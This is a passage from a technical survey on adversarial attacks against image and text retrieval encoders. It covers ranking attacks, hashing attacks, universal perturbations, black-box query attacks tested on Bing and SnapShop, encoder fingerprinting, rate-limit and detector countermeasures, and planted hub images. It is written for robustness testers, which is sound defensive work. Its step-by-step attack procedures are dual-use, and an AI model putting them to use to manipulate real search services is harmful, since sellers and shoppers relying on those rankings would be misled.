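Changing the query changes its distance to every image, so projected gradient descent (PGD) moves the query towards the chosen candidates and away from the images ranked above them.

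Zhou and colleagues tested both attacks on undefended ResNet-18 encoders. With perturbations limited to 8/255, they ran 32 PGD steps of 1/255 each, enough for a pixel value to cross the permitted range twice. They reported ranks as percentages of the gallery, with 0 at the top and 100 at the bottom. They picked candidates for promotion at random, so the average rank started near 50, and candidates for demotion from the top 1%. On CUB, the candidate attack changed the average rank to 0.0 for promotion and 100.0 for demotion, and the query attack changed it to 0.0 and 99.9. The figures for CARS and SOP were within one point of these.

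When the gallery is large, reporting the average rank as a percentage can make an attack look more successful than it is. CUB has about 5,900 test images, so an average rank of 0.0% means third place or better. SOP has about 60,000, so the candidate attack's average rank of 0.1% there means a position of around 60, too low for the first page of a shop's search results. A few failures can raise an average a lot, so many of the promoted items may still have reached the top. A tester who cares about the first page should count how many items reach it.

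Promoting an item for several queries is much harder than for one. On CARS at 2/255, the candidate attack brought an item to 0.5% for one randomly chosen query but only to 26.6% for ten. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that a picture cannot be close to two queries that are far apart. Demotion weakened only from 99.6% to 98.6%, because the ten queries all came from the item's neighbourhood and a single movement takes it away from all of them.

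### Keeping the other results plausible

A query attack that only cares about the chosen items can fill the rest of the list with irrelevant pictures. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues add a term that protects $C_{SP}$, the five best matches for the clean query other than the chosen items. An attack that buries the items in $C$ then has the loss

$$L = L_{\text{QA-}}(\tilde q, C) + \xi\, L_{\text{QA+}}(\tilde q, C_{SP}).$$

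The second term is close to zero while the five matches stay at the top, and grows as they slip. In their first version of the attack, *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020), the weight $\xi$ was a constant. The later version makes it depend on how far the matches have slipped:

$$\xi = \min\big(10^9,\ e^{\,\zeta L_{\text{QA+}}(\tilde q,\,C_{SP})}\big),$$

where $\zeta$ is a large constant. The weight is near 1 while the list looks normal and rises so steeply afterwards that PGD restores the five matches before doing anything else.

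This protection removes most of the attack's effect. On CARS at 8/255, the plain query attack moved a top item 99.6% of the way down the ranking on average, while the version with the extra term moved it to 3.8%. In a gallery of about 8,100 images, 3.8% is still roughly position 300, so the shopper would no longer see the item. The protected matches would stay within the top 0.6%.

A larger budget can make this attack weaker. At 2/255, the same attack on CARS pushed the item further down, to 10.0%. Zhou and colleagues explain that a large perturbation displaces the protected matches so quickly that the penalty dominates, and PGD uses its remaining steps to bring them back. An attacker allowed 8/255 can still choose a perturbation of 2/255, so the encoder is no safer at the larger budget. When this happens, the tester should report the result of the strongest attack found at any budget up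 to the stated one.

### Attacks that ask one question about one query

Zhou and colleagues compute ERS, their overall robustness score, from the candidate and query attacks and five others. Each of these five perturbs a single query and tests something narrower.

The embedding-shift attack maximises

$$\lVert f(q+r)-f(q)\rVert$$

and so measures how far a perturbation can move the query's embedding in any direction. It needs neither labels nor a gallery, which makes it the easiest of the attacks to run on a new encoder. One detail can spoil it. At the clean image the distance is zero and has no useful gradient, so PGD has to start from a slightly different image.

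Targeted mismatch asks whether one picture can return another picture's results. Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, proposed it as a way to protect privacy. A user who wants to know whether a sensitive photo is in circulation can perturb a picture of a flower until its embedding matches the photo's, then search with the flower. The loss is

$$L = 1 - f(x)^\top f(x_t) + \lambda\lVert x-x_c\rVert^2,$$

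where $x_t$ is the hidden photo, $x_c$ the flower and $x$ the picture that the user submits. The first part is one minus the cosine similarity, and the second keeps the picture looking like the flower.

This formulation penalises changes to the picture but sets no fixed budget, so the changes can be large. With $\lambda = 0$, the average similarity to the hidden photo was 0.990, but the distortion that Tolias and colleagues report corresponds to a typical change of about 34 levels out of 255, which is easy to see. With $\lambda = 10$, the typical change fell to about 7 levels and the similarity to 0.767. A visible change does not matter to a user who only wants to hide the photo. Zhou and colleagues drop the penalty, apply the usual budget and choose the target at random. On CUB at 8/255, the perturbed query reached a similarity of 0.883 to its target, which is a distance of 0.48, compared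 with about 1.41 between random points.

Tolias and colleagues also tested retrieval on a benchmark of Paris landmarks with an AlexNet encoder. They compared the mean average precision of searches using the disguised picture with that of searches using the hidden photo. When the attacker knew the whole encoder, both scored 41.3. The attack lost some accuracy when the attacker assumed the wrong pooling, the step that condenses a network's feature maps into one vector. When the encoder used sum pooling instead of the assumed type, the similarity was 0.909 and precision fell by 4.4 points from 32.9. Matching the distribution of values in each feature map, instead of the final vector, cut that loss to 0.1 points.

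Image size caused more trouble, because shrinking an upload to the encoder's input size can remove the fine detail that makes up a perturbation. Tolias and colleagues optimised over several sizes at once and blurred the image slightly before each reduction. For a ResNet-18 given 512-pixel images, blurring reduced the loss of precision on the Paris benchmark from 20.7 points to 11.9. A tester should therefore attack the whole path from uploaded file to embedding, including the resizing. An attack on the network alone may fail in the service for reasons that an attacker could easily work around.

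Learning-to-misrank tries to reverse the whole list. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, introduced it for systems that find one person across several cameras, and trained a network to produce the perturbations. The simplified version of Zhou and colleagues uses PGD with the loss

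$$L_{\text{LTM}} = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{n} d(\tilde q,n)-\min_{p} d(\tilde q,p)\Big),$$

where $n$ runs over pictures of other classes and $p$ over pictures of the query's own class. The loss reaches zero only when every wrong picture is at least as close to the query as the nearest correct one.

Greedy top-1 misranking has a more modest goal. It finds the wrong picture closest to the clean query and minimises the query's distance to it, to test whether this most easily confused item can rank first. Greedy top-1 translocation uses the query attack to push down whichever picture ranked first, right or wrong, and checks whether it stays in the top four. It needs no class labels and shows how stable the visible results are.

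The table gives the results for the undefended ResNet-18 encoders at 8/255. Their clean R@1 was 53.9 on CUB, 62.5 on CARS and 62.9 on SOP.

| Attack | Question | Measure | CUB | CARS | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding shift | How far can the query's embedding move? | R@1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Targeted mismatch | Can the query imitate an unrelated picture? | Cosine similarity to the target | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.845 |
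| Learning-to-misrank | Can all wrong results overtake all right ones? | R@1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Greedy top-1 misranking | Can the closest wrong result take first place? | R@1 | 14.1 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Greedy top-1 translocation | Does the first result stay in the top four? | Share of queries where it stays | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The embedding-shift attack reduces R@1 to zero even though its loss doesn't target a specific wrong image. The average shift of about 1.8 moves the query so far from its own class that almost any image from another class is closer.

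Greedy top-1 misranking is the least effective attack, although its goal looks the easiest. This is probably because its target starts close to the query, so correct images are also near the target, and the loss does nothing to push them away. Running only this attack would overstate the CUB encoder's robustness, since its R@1 is 14.1 here but 0 under two other attacks. Testing whether the top result survives requires a loss that includes both correct and incorrect candidates.

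### Rank-PGD and the trouble with hinges

Kira and colleagues use such a loss in rank-PGD, the attack behind their 2026 results on place recognition. For a perturbed query $x'$ it computes the score

$$s(x') = m + \min_{p}\lVert f(x')-p\rVert - \min_{n}\lVert f(x')-n\rVert,$$

where $p$ runs over the embeddings of all correct places, $n$ over the five wrong places nearest to the clean query, and the margin $m$ is 0.1. The attack makes the score as large as possible. Once it exceeds $m$, some wrong place is closer than every correct one and the top result is wrong.

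The procedure is as follows:

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget on later attempts.
2. Take $T$ PGD steps of size $2\varepsilon/T$ in the direction that raises the score.
3. Keep the image with the highest score from any step.
4. Rank the full database for that image and count the attack as successful if no correct place comes first.

The last step is necessary because the score only tracks five wrong places. The query may end up next to a sixth.

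The margin adds a constant to the score, so it does not affect the gradient. It would matter if the attack maximised the usual training loss, $\max(0, s)$, known as a hinge. Maximising the training loss is the standard way to attack classifiers, but the hinge has no gradient for queries whose gap between right and wrong exceeds the margin, which are the ones the encoder gets right with confidence. Suppose the margin is 0.1, the nearest correct place is at distance 0.4 and the nearest wrong one is at 0.9. The score is 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the hinge is zero and gives no gradient, as with a satisfied triplet in training. PGD then leaves the image unchanged, and the query counts as robust. A random starting point helps only if the noise happens to bring the gap below the margin. Kira and colleagues therefore maximise the score itself, which has a gradient at any gap.

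The candidate and query attacks also contain hinges, but they do not have this fault. Their hinges encode the attacker's goal and PGD minimises them, so a term becomes flat only when the attacker has already succeeded on that pair. The fault appears when a test tries to increase a hinge that encodes the defender's goal. This mistake produces high scores and no error message, so anyone reviewing a robustness claim for a model trained with the triplet loss should check whether the attack code makes it.

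Kira and colleagues ran rank-PGD with 20 steps on the released versions of SuperVLAD and BoQ, which both build on DINOv2. Clean R@1 across the four benchmarks ranged from 68.9 to 92.3 for SuperVLAD and from 74.5 to 93.7 for BoQ. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, R@1 fell to 0.0 on all four for SuperVLAD and to at most 0.2 for BoQ. At 2/255 and above, it was 0.0 for both models on every benchmark. One of the benchmarks, Nordland, consists of frames along a railway line, and any frame within ten of the right one counts as correct, so the attack had to displace up to 21 correct answers per query.

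Kira and colleagues later built their defence starting from these undefended models. Both models score about zero even at a budget of 1/255, so that budget is too large to rank them.

SuperVLAD's last layers compare the images in a batch with one another, so an image's embedding depends on which other images are in the batch. Those images could change whether an attack on a query succeeds, so Kira and colleagues encoded every query and database image on its own. A 20-step attack on all 27,592 Nordland queries takes about 6.6 hours per model and budget, so they attacked at most 1,000 queries per benchmark, spaced evenly along the route. When none of 1,000 queries survives, the true survival rate is very likely below 0.3%. That is precise enough here, but comparing two defences one percentage point apart would require more queries.

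### Attacks on binary codes

Some large systems store short binary codes instead of full embeddings. An embedding of 768 numbers takes about 3,000 bytes and a 48-bit code takes six. The encoder computes $K$ numbers and keeps only their signs,

$$h = \text{sign}(f(x)),$$

and the search sorts candidates by Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two codes differ. The sign function blocks PGD in the same way that ranks do: it is flat everywhere except at the jump from −1 to +1, so its gradient carries no information.

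Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, get past this in two moves. With bits written as −1 and +1, the Hamming distance between two codes equals $\tfrac12(K - h_i^\top h_j)$, so making it small is the same as making the inner product large. They then replace the sign with the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve that also runs from −1 to +1. To bring a picture's code close to a target code $h_a$, PGD minimises

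$$-\frac{1}{K}\,h_a^\top \tanh\big(\alpha f(x')\big).$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how closely the curve approximates the jump. At $\alpha = 1$ the approximation is close for large outputs, but the curve is also nearly flat there. If one bit's output is 0.5 and another's is 5, the slopes are about 0.79 and 0.0002, so PGD barely changes the second bit's output. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the slopes are 0.100 and 0.079, and the two bits count almost equally. Bai and colleagues keep $\alpha$ at 0.1 for the first 1,000 iterations, so that the outputs of bits far from flipping start to move, and then raise it in stages to 1.0 over the next 1,000. A tester who attacks a hashing system with a steep curve from the start may wrongly conclude that it is robust, as with the hinge.

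To make a query return pictures of cats, the attacker encodes a few cat pictures and sets each bit of the target code $h_a$ to the value that most of their codes have. Hamming distance is the number of bits that differ, so taking the majority value for each bit minimizes the total distance to those codes. Copying the code of a single random cat picture works less well because that picture may be atypical.

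The experiment used VGG-11 encoders, 100 query pictures and target codes set by a vote among nine pictures of the target class. It measured mean average precision as if the target class were the correct answer. With 48-bit codes on ImageNet, unperturbed queries scored 1.6 and queries with random noise of the same size as the attack scored 1.9. Perturbing queries toward the code of a single target picture raised the score to 62.5, and using the voted code raised it to 82.3. The encoder's ordinary precision on unperturbed queries was 67.8, so pictures of something else, perturbed toward the voted code, retrieved the target class more reliably than real pictures of that class did. A plausible explanation is that the voted code lies near the middle of the class, while the codes of real pictures are often near its edge.

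The budget in this experiment was 0.032 "of normalized data". That is about 8/255 if the figure is in pixel units and about 2/255 if it is in rescaled units, so the result is hard to compare with others.

An attacker who only wants wrong results tries to move the query's code away from a code that represents its class. *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (2023) points out that the obvious loss for this, the inner product between the class code and the encoder's outputs, also rewards changes that flip no bits. Suppose the class code has +1 in two places and the outputs there are −3 and 0.5. The first bit has already flipped. Pushing its output to −4 improves the loss as much as moving the second output from 0.5 to −0.5, but only the second change flips a bit. The proposed attack therefore concentrates on bits that have not yet flipped.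 *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* (2023) uses the smooth curve for both kinds of attack, and its procedure works with any of the common hashing networks because it does not depend on how they learned their codes.

Later attacks use a generative model instead of running a separate optimisation for each picture. *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing* (2021) trains a generator that can target any chosen class, and *DiffHash* (2025) uses a diffusion model guided by text. The gradient attack is still the natural starting point for a white-box test because it needs no extra training and a tester can inspect each step.

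### One perturbation for many images

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a pattern that an attacker computes once and can add to any image. It suits someone who can tamper with a stream of uploads or a camera feed but has no time to run PGD on every image.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, compared three losses for finding such a pattern $\delta$. They first sorted their training pictures into clusters by embedding. The simplest loss treats the clusters as classes and attacks a classifier trained to recognise them. The second works on pairs and turns the triplet loss around:

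$$L(\delta)=\sum \max\big(0,\ \alpha + d(f_j, f_i') - d(f_k, f_i')\big).$$

Here $f_i'$ is the embedding of picture $i$ with the pattern added, $f_k$ is an embedding from the same cluster as picture $i$, and $f_j$ is one from the cluster farthest away. The loss falls as the picture moves away from its neighbours and towards the most distant cluster. The third loss uses the whole ranked list. It weights each swap between a pair of results by how much the swap would damage a standard ranking score, so changes near the top count most.

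One pattern has to work on pictures of different sizes, so the method resizes each training picture at random, stretches the pattern to fit, computes the gradient and updates the pattern within its budget. When the pattern reaches the budget's limits and can no longer change usefully, the method halves its values and continues.

Li, Ji and colleagues computed their patterns from 1,691 pictures and tested them against six encoders on photographs of landmarks in Oxford and Paris. Patterns computed with the whole-list loss reduced the clean scores by 48% to 68%, averaged over several measures. For the strongest encoder, a ResNet-101, mean average precision fell from 86.2 to 31.7 on Oxford and from 90.7 to 32.1 on Paris. On the revised Paris benchmark at medium difficulty, the share of correct pictures among the first ten results fell from 98% to 29%.

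An attack borrowed from classification would have missed most of this vulnerability. On the same ResNet-101, the classifier-style loss reduced the clean scores by only 24%, compared with 67% for the pair loss and 68% for the whole-list loss. Most of the gain comes from attacking distances. The more elaborate whole-list loss added between one and four points over the pair loss across the six encoders.

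Random resizing made an even larger difference than the choice between the two ranking losses. For an AlexNet encoder, a pattern trained at 362 pixels only lowered the clean scores by 17%, one trained at 1,024 pixels lowered them by 25%, and one trained on random sizes between 256 and 1,024 pixels lowered them by 57%. As with targeted mismatch, testing with an attack that ignores resizing overstates a system's robustness.

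A universal pattern is still weaker than a perturbation made for one picture. It left about a third of the precision intact on the landmark benchmarks, whereas attacks on individual queries routinely reduce R@1 to zero on the benchmarks used to test them. Zhou and colleagues leave universal attacks out of their test set for this reason. Resistance to one fixed pattern is also weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who can compute a new one.

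The idea has since spread to encoders that handle both pictures and text. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) learns one pattern for all pictures and a word to substitute into captions. It learns both on a substitute model, without access to the encoder it attacks.

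## Testing without access to the model

Someone without the encoder's weights can use a transfer attack or a query attack. A transfer attack perturbs an image against a substitute encoder. It may need only one search on the service, but it has no way to correct a perturbation that fails. A query attack uses the service's search results to correct the perturbation, which takes dozens to thousands of searches that the operator might notice.

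### Building a substitute

The simplest substitute is a public network, such as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. An outsider can get closer to the target by copying the way it ranks pictures. QAIR, the attack by Li and colleagues, does this in three steps:

1. Search with any picture and collect the first 1,000 results.
2. Pick ten of them, evenly spaced down the list, and search with each.
3. Do the same with ten results from each of those searches, and then once more.

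This takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 searches. The result lists supply training triplets without labels. The searched picture is the anchor, and the higher-ranked of any two results is the positive. The substitute then trains on an ordinary triplet loss with a margin of 0.05. The method relies on long result lists, so the outsider would probably need more searches to get an equally varied sample from a service that shows only 50 results.

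Perturbations made on a substitute model transferred well in Li and colleagues' tests. The team attacked an encoder trained on CUB, changing each value by at most 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255 if the figure is in pixel units. The encoder's R@1 on 100 clean test pictures was 61. A single gradient step on the substitute lowered this to 33, repeated small steps to 28, and repeated steps with momentum, which keeps part of the previous step's direction, to 20. The full query attack lowered it to 16. With only 100 pictures, the four-point gap could be chance, so the momentum transfer attack damaged the top result about as much as querying did.

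### One public encoder, many services

When a service uses a public encoder unchanged, an outsider can develop attacks on an exact copy of it. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) presents an attack on vision transformers and CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. The attack needs the encoder's weights but no labels, captions or knowledge of what the service does with the embeddings. One perturbed picture can therefore disrupt a search engine, a captioning tool and a classifier that use the same encoder.

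The attack combines two losses. One moves the image's embedding away from its clean position, like the embedding-shift attack used in white-box tests. The other changes the last layer's attention, the weights that set how much each patch of the image draws on the others. With a budget of 2/255, the combined attack made three sizes of vision transformer misclassify 97.4% to 98.4% of images. Moving the embedding alone caused 96.5% to 98.1% to be misclassified, so the attention loss added less than one percentage point.

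Silva and colleagues also disrupted retrieval between images and text. They found that attacks on the embedding are suited to retrieval and classification, while attacks on attention are suited to tasks that depend on fine detail, such as captioning. A tester of a retrieval system can therefore start with the simpler embedding loss. If the service has fine-tuned its encoder, the public weights no longer match it exactly, and the tester has to measure how much of the attack's effect carries over to the service.

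In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) show how an outsider can identify which public encoder a text search service uses. Their attacker has a copy of the document collection and a list of candidate models that includes the right one. The service returns a few documents for each query, and the attacker ignores their order. The attacker runs the same query offline with every candidate and discards the candidates that return a different set of documents.

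They tried this with 13 open models on about 7,400 passages from MS MARCO, a collection built from Bing searches. Of 7,433 questions written by a language model, 1,249 distinguished all the models when the system returned three passages, and 4,547 did so when it returned five, because longer lists leave more room for the results to differ. All 11 strings of random characters also worked. In a test on AnythingLLM, an open-source document assistant, the language model usually refused to answer such strings, but the software still returned the retrieved passages.

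Many search systems add a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first results and keeps the best few. Adding one raised the number of separating questions at three passages to 1,860. This may not help the attacker, because a reranker also changes what the right model returns. An attacker who compares the service with candidates that have no reranker may discard the right model along with the others.

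Raelijohn and colleagues demonstrated the method only on text. The same process of elimination should work for images if the outsider can copy the gallery and the service uses one of the listed encoders without further training. A shop's catalogue is public, so copying it mainly takes effort. If the shop has fine-tuned its encoder, however, the encoder would no longer match any on the list.

### How QAIR uses the result list

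In QAIR, the attacker tries to replace all of the top $K$ results for a picture, with $K = 16$ in most of the experiments. Like a rank, this outcome does not respond to most small changes to the picture, so the attacker needs a number that falls gradually. The attacker could count how many of the original results remain, but that count does not change when the best match drops from first to tenth place.

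Li and colleagues therefore weight each result by its position:

$$\omega_i = \frac{2^{K-i}-1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(2^{K-j}-1\big)}.$$

With $K = 16$, the first result carries about half of the total weight and the second about a quarter. If the picture originally in place $i$ now stands in place $\pi(i)$, it adds the product of the two weights to the loss:

$$L = \sum_{i}\omega_i\,\omega_{\pi(i)}.$$

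Pictures that have left the top $K$ add nothing to the loss. With $K = 3$, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so an unchanged list has a loss of $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. Swapping the top two results lowers it to 0.375. If the best match drops to second place and the other two disappear, the loss is 0.19. The last place has no weight, so the loss can reach zero while an original result is still in the top $K$. A tester should compare the original and new lists before counting a success.

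The service's answers give this loss but not its gradient, which QAIR estimates with help from the substitute:

1. Run a few white-box steps on the substitute to find a direction that moves the picture's embedding away from those of the original results.
2. Search with the picture shifted a little in that direction and compute the loss.
3. Compare this with the loss for the current picture, step whichever way lowers it, and clip the result to the budget.
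4. If the loss has not changed, double the size of the trial shift for the next round.

Each round uses two searches. Li and colleagues set a cap of 200 searches per picture, not counting the 1,111 used to build the substitute model. Building it adds about one search per picture for someone attacking 1,000 pictures, but all 1,111 for someone attacking only one.

The attacks targeted BN-Inception encoders trained with the multi-similarity loss. The table shows the share of attacks that replaced all 16 results, for 100 pictures from CUB and 250 each from SOP and In-Shop, a benchmark of clothing photographs.

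| Search direction | Loss | CUB | SOP | In-Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Count | 1% | 48% | 31% |
| From an ImageNet network | Count | 32% | 81% | 78% |
| From the copied substitute | Count | 37% | 84% | 84% |
| From the copied substitute | Position-weighted | 69% | 90% | 92% |

The last version needed an average of 93 searches on CUB and 35 on SOP and In-Shop. R@1 fell from 61 to 16 on CUB, from 72.4 to 1.6 on SOP and from 64.2 to 0.8 on In-Shop. CUB is harder to attack because the gallery has dozens of pictures of each bird species, and the perturbed query has to move away from all the pictures of its own species.

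Copying the service's ranking added only two to six points over an off-the-shelf ImageNet network, so preventing outsiders from copying the encoder would not have protected the service much. The position-weighted loss made a far larger difference on CUB. Raising the cap on searches from 200 to 1,000 increased success on CUB only from 69% to 73%, probably because the substitute keeps producing similar directions even when they fail. Success varied more with the choice of substitute, from 54% for a VGG-16 to 73% for a DenseNet-121.

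An attack with a low success rate can still cut R@1 sharply. Against one DenseNet-121 target, QAIR replaced all 16 results for only 27% of the pictures, yet R@1 fell from 66 to 12. An operator who cares about the top result would consider that encoder broken, though one who cares about the whole first page might not. A report on a query attack should give both measures, along with the perturbation budget and the limit on searches.

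Older attacks needed far more searches to do the same. HopSkipJumpAttack, designed for classifiers, starts from a picture that already gives wrong results and gradually makes it look like the original. With up to 10,000 searches per picture, it reduced R@1 on SOP to 0 but stayed within the budget for only 42% of the pictures. Another method of this type succeeded on 95% of In-Shop pictures, slightly more than QAIR, using an average of about 3,000 searches.

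### DAIR and the order attack

*DAIR* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) has the same goal as QAIR but handles the jumps in the result list differently. It replaces the abrupt outcome with a smoothed utility function, which an optimiser can improve step by step. In general, averaging a score over many slightly different pictures makes it change gradually instead of jumping. The attack also uses a substitute encoder to choose which variations to try, so it wastes fewer searches. In the paper's comparison on benchmark data, DAIR did better than earlier attacks that observe only success or failure.

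A seller may want to move a product from fifth place to second among similar products rather than ruin the whole result list. Shoppers click more on products near the top, so the move could be worth money, and it would look normal. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, perturb the query so that $k$ chosen results appear in an order the attacker specifies.

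With white-box access, PGD can minimise a loss made of distance inequalities. Without it, Zhou and colleagues score the visible list pair by pair. Each pair of chosen items earns +1 if both are visible and in the required order, and −1 otherwise. The average over all pairs, $\tau_S$, runs from −1 to 1, and

$$\frac{\tau_S+1}{2}$$

is the share of pairs in the right order. If the attacker asks for a random order and changes nothing, that share is 50% on average. Some orders are impossible. If three embeddings lie on a straight line in the order 1, 2, 3, no query can rank them 1, 3, 2.

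To raise $\tau_S$, the attack uses SPSA, which estimates a gradient by changing all the pixels at random and comparing scores. It perturbs the image on a coarse 32 by 32 grid, which reduces the number of values to choose from 150,528 to 3,072. On SOP, with a budget of 4/255, 1,000 searches and the first 50 results visible, SPSA put 64% of the pairs among the top five items in the required order. Trying random perturbations and keeping the best gave 61%, and the white-box attack gave 72%. Most of SPSA's gain over 50% can therefore be achieved by trial and error, and the estimated gradient adds little.

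### Tests on live search services

All three attacks were then tested on real services in 2021. Li and colleagues attacked Bing Visual Search with 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the substitute model and at most 200 searches per picture. An attack succeeded if none of the original top $K$ results remained in the new top $K$. They set $K = 100$ because Bing's gallery often holds thousands of pictures similar to the query. The perturbation budget was 0.1, or about 25 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale.

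*Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* tested the order attack on Bing and on SnapShop, the visual search of the Chinese retailer JD. SnapShop returned 50 results and allowed each user 500 searches a day. Each trial used a random picture from SOP, a random target order and 100 searches. The table includes the results for both services.

| Service | Goal | Pictures or trials | Search cap | Budget | Result |
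|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | Replace the top 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.1 | 98% success, 33 searches on average |
| SnapShop | Reorder 5 items | 204 | 100 | 1/255 | $\tau_S$ = 0.390, or 69.5% of pairs |
| SnapShop | Reorder 10 items | 200 | 100 | 1/255 | 0.187, or 59.4% |
| SnapShop | Reorder 25 items | 153 | 100 | 1/255 | 0.039, or 52.0% |
| Bing | Reorder 5 items | 105 | 100 | 8/255 | 0.452, or 72.6% |
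| Bing | Reorder 10 items | 95 | 100 | 8/255 | 0.152, or 57.6% |
| Bing | Reorder 25 items | 93 | 100 | 8/255 | 0.001, or 50.1% |

In a separate demonstration on SnapShop, Zhou and colleagues used 200 searches, taking about 170 seconds, to put the top five results for a picture of traditional Chinese clothing in exactly the order they wanted. In other cases, one of the chosen items dropped out of the list. The attack had no effect on some unusual queries, such as a machine-learning textbook, because many of the results had identical similarity scores.

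Chen and colleagues tested DAIR on Bing and on Face++, a face-search service, and reported that a successful attack took several hundred searches. In their Bing example, a picture of a wardrobe returned carpets after the attack. These results show that DAIR can work on such services, but the number of searches per success does not indicate how often an attempt would succeed.

The 98% success rate for Bing is hard to interpret because success means only that the list changed completely. In a gallery with thousands of similar pictures, the new results can be just as relevant as the old ones, and Li and colleagues show a case where this happened. Random noise may also replace many results. When Zhou and colleagues tried random perturbations on SnapShop to choose a budget, changes of up to 8/255 usually left at most one of the original top five results in the top 50. Bing was less sensitive to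 small changes, but QAIR's budget on Bing was about three times as large. A tester would need the success rate for random noise of the same size to know how much of the 98% is due to the attack, but Li and colleagues don't report it for Bing.

For the order results, a random target order gives a baseline of 50%. Reordering five items clearly worked on both services, but for 25 items the effect was tiny on SnapShop and absent on Bing. The attack was also unreliable across pictures, with $\tau_S$ for five items on SnapShop ranging from −0.6 to 1. The two services can't be compared fairly because the budgets differ and Bing may have processed uploads in a way that removes small changes.

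Tests like these can prove that an outsider could manipulate a particular service at a particular time, but they do not measure how robust the service is today. Li and colleagues warned that Bing changed its engine often enough for some of their pictures to stop working within days. To measure current robustness, an operator has to repeat the attack on the present system, using unperturbed and randomly perturbed pictures for comparison.

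### Countermeasures

A daily search limit works best against attacks that need many searches. SnapShop's limit of 500 would stretch a 10,000-search attack on one picture over 20 days. QAIR, which averaged 33 searches per picture on Bing, could still finish 15 pictures a day, and copying an encoder with 1,111 searches would take three days. The order trials on SnapShop used about 55,700 searches in total, which would take one account 111 days, so a limit does slow large-scale work for anyone with a single account.

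Hiding similarity scores would not have stopped any of the tests on SnapShop, because Zhou and colleagues ignored the scores the service returned with each result to make the attack harder. An attacker who used the scores could probably estimate gradients with fewer searches, so hiding them still has some value. Shorter result lists helped more in the order experiments. Showing only the top five results instead of the top 50 reduced the share of correctly ordered pairs on SOP at 4/255 from 64% to 58%, but it would also make the page less useful to shoppers.

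To hide which encoder it uses, a service can withhold results below a minimum similarity. In the text experiments of Raelijohn and colleagues, a threshold of 0.6 cut the number of questions that distinguished between encoders from 1,249 to 194, and 0.75 cut it to eight. At 0.5, none of the random strings still worked. The right threshold depends on the model. One model kept its full search quality at 0.75, but for another, the share of relevant passages found in the first 1,000 results fell from 54% to 2% at 0.6. An assistant could also hide the retrieved passages, but then users could not check where an answer came from.

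Query attacks send a long run of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users rarely do. A detector can store a compact fingerprint of each upload, compare new uploads with the stored ones and block an account that sends too many near-copies. Using the service's own embedding as the fingerprint is risky because the attack is designed to change it. These detectors come mainly from research on classifiers, but attacks on retrieval systems produce the same pattern of queries.

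An attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid it by cropping, rotating or recolouring each picture so that consecutive uploads look less alike, using the detector's rejections to learn how much variation is enough. Such adaptive attacks broke earlier detectors that had appeared secure. Newer detectors have reportedly stopped every attempt by a leading adaptive attack, but that attack was designed before them, and an operator should want to see them tested against one designed to defeat them. Attackers can also spread their searches over many accounts, or wait until the stored history expires. A stricter detector catches more of this but also blocks more honest users, since a shopper may well photograph the same armchair five times.

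Transfer attacks largely evade both rate limits and detectors of repeated similar searches, because the attacker creates the image offline and uploads it once. When the service uses an unmodified public encoder, that image can be as effective as one made with white-box access.

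## Testing the gallery for planted images

Marketplaces take listing photos from sellers, search engines index pages that anyone can publish, and company assistants search documents that many employees can upload. An attacker who adds an item to such a collection can affect other people's search results without altering their queries. Some planted items target a single query, while others are hubs, which are near neighbours of very many queries. One hub can affect most searches. Hubs also form without an attacker, so a tester has to know what a normal gallery looks like.

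### Why galleries have natural hubs

The $k$-occurrence of an item $x$, written $N_k(x)$, is the number of items in a collection that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. The average is always $k$, because every item has $k$ neighbours, but some items can have a far higher count. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) measured the skewness of $N_k$ for 10,000 uniformly random points with $k = 5$. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and grows as a few items' counts rise above the rest. It was 0.12 in three dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. Skewness also tended to rise with dimension across 50 real datasets, though less strongly.

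Items near the centre of the data have a small advantage. If queries $q$ are spread around a mean $\mu$, the average squared distance from an item $g$ to a query is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert q-g\rVert^2 = \lVert g-\mu\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert q-\mu\rVert^2.$$

The second term is the same for every item, so an item closer to the mean is closer to queries on average. This hardly affects which item is nearest in three dimensions, where distances vary a lot, but it determines the result of many searches in hundreds of dimensions, where nearly all distances are about equal. Criteo AI Lab's *On Nearest Neighbors and Hubs in High-Dimensional Data* explains that hubs need many dimensions and some centre in the data. Radovanović and colleagues cite earlier results that imply random points on a torus, which has no centre, form no hubs.

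### Turning a picture into a hub

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, showed that an attacker can turn almost any picture, such as an advertisement, into a hub. The attacker collects a set $Q$ of typical queries. With embeddings of length 1, a picture's average cosine similarity to these queries equals its inner product with their mean,

$$c = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} f_Q(q),$$

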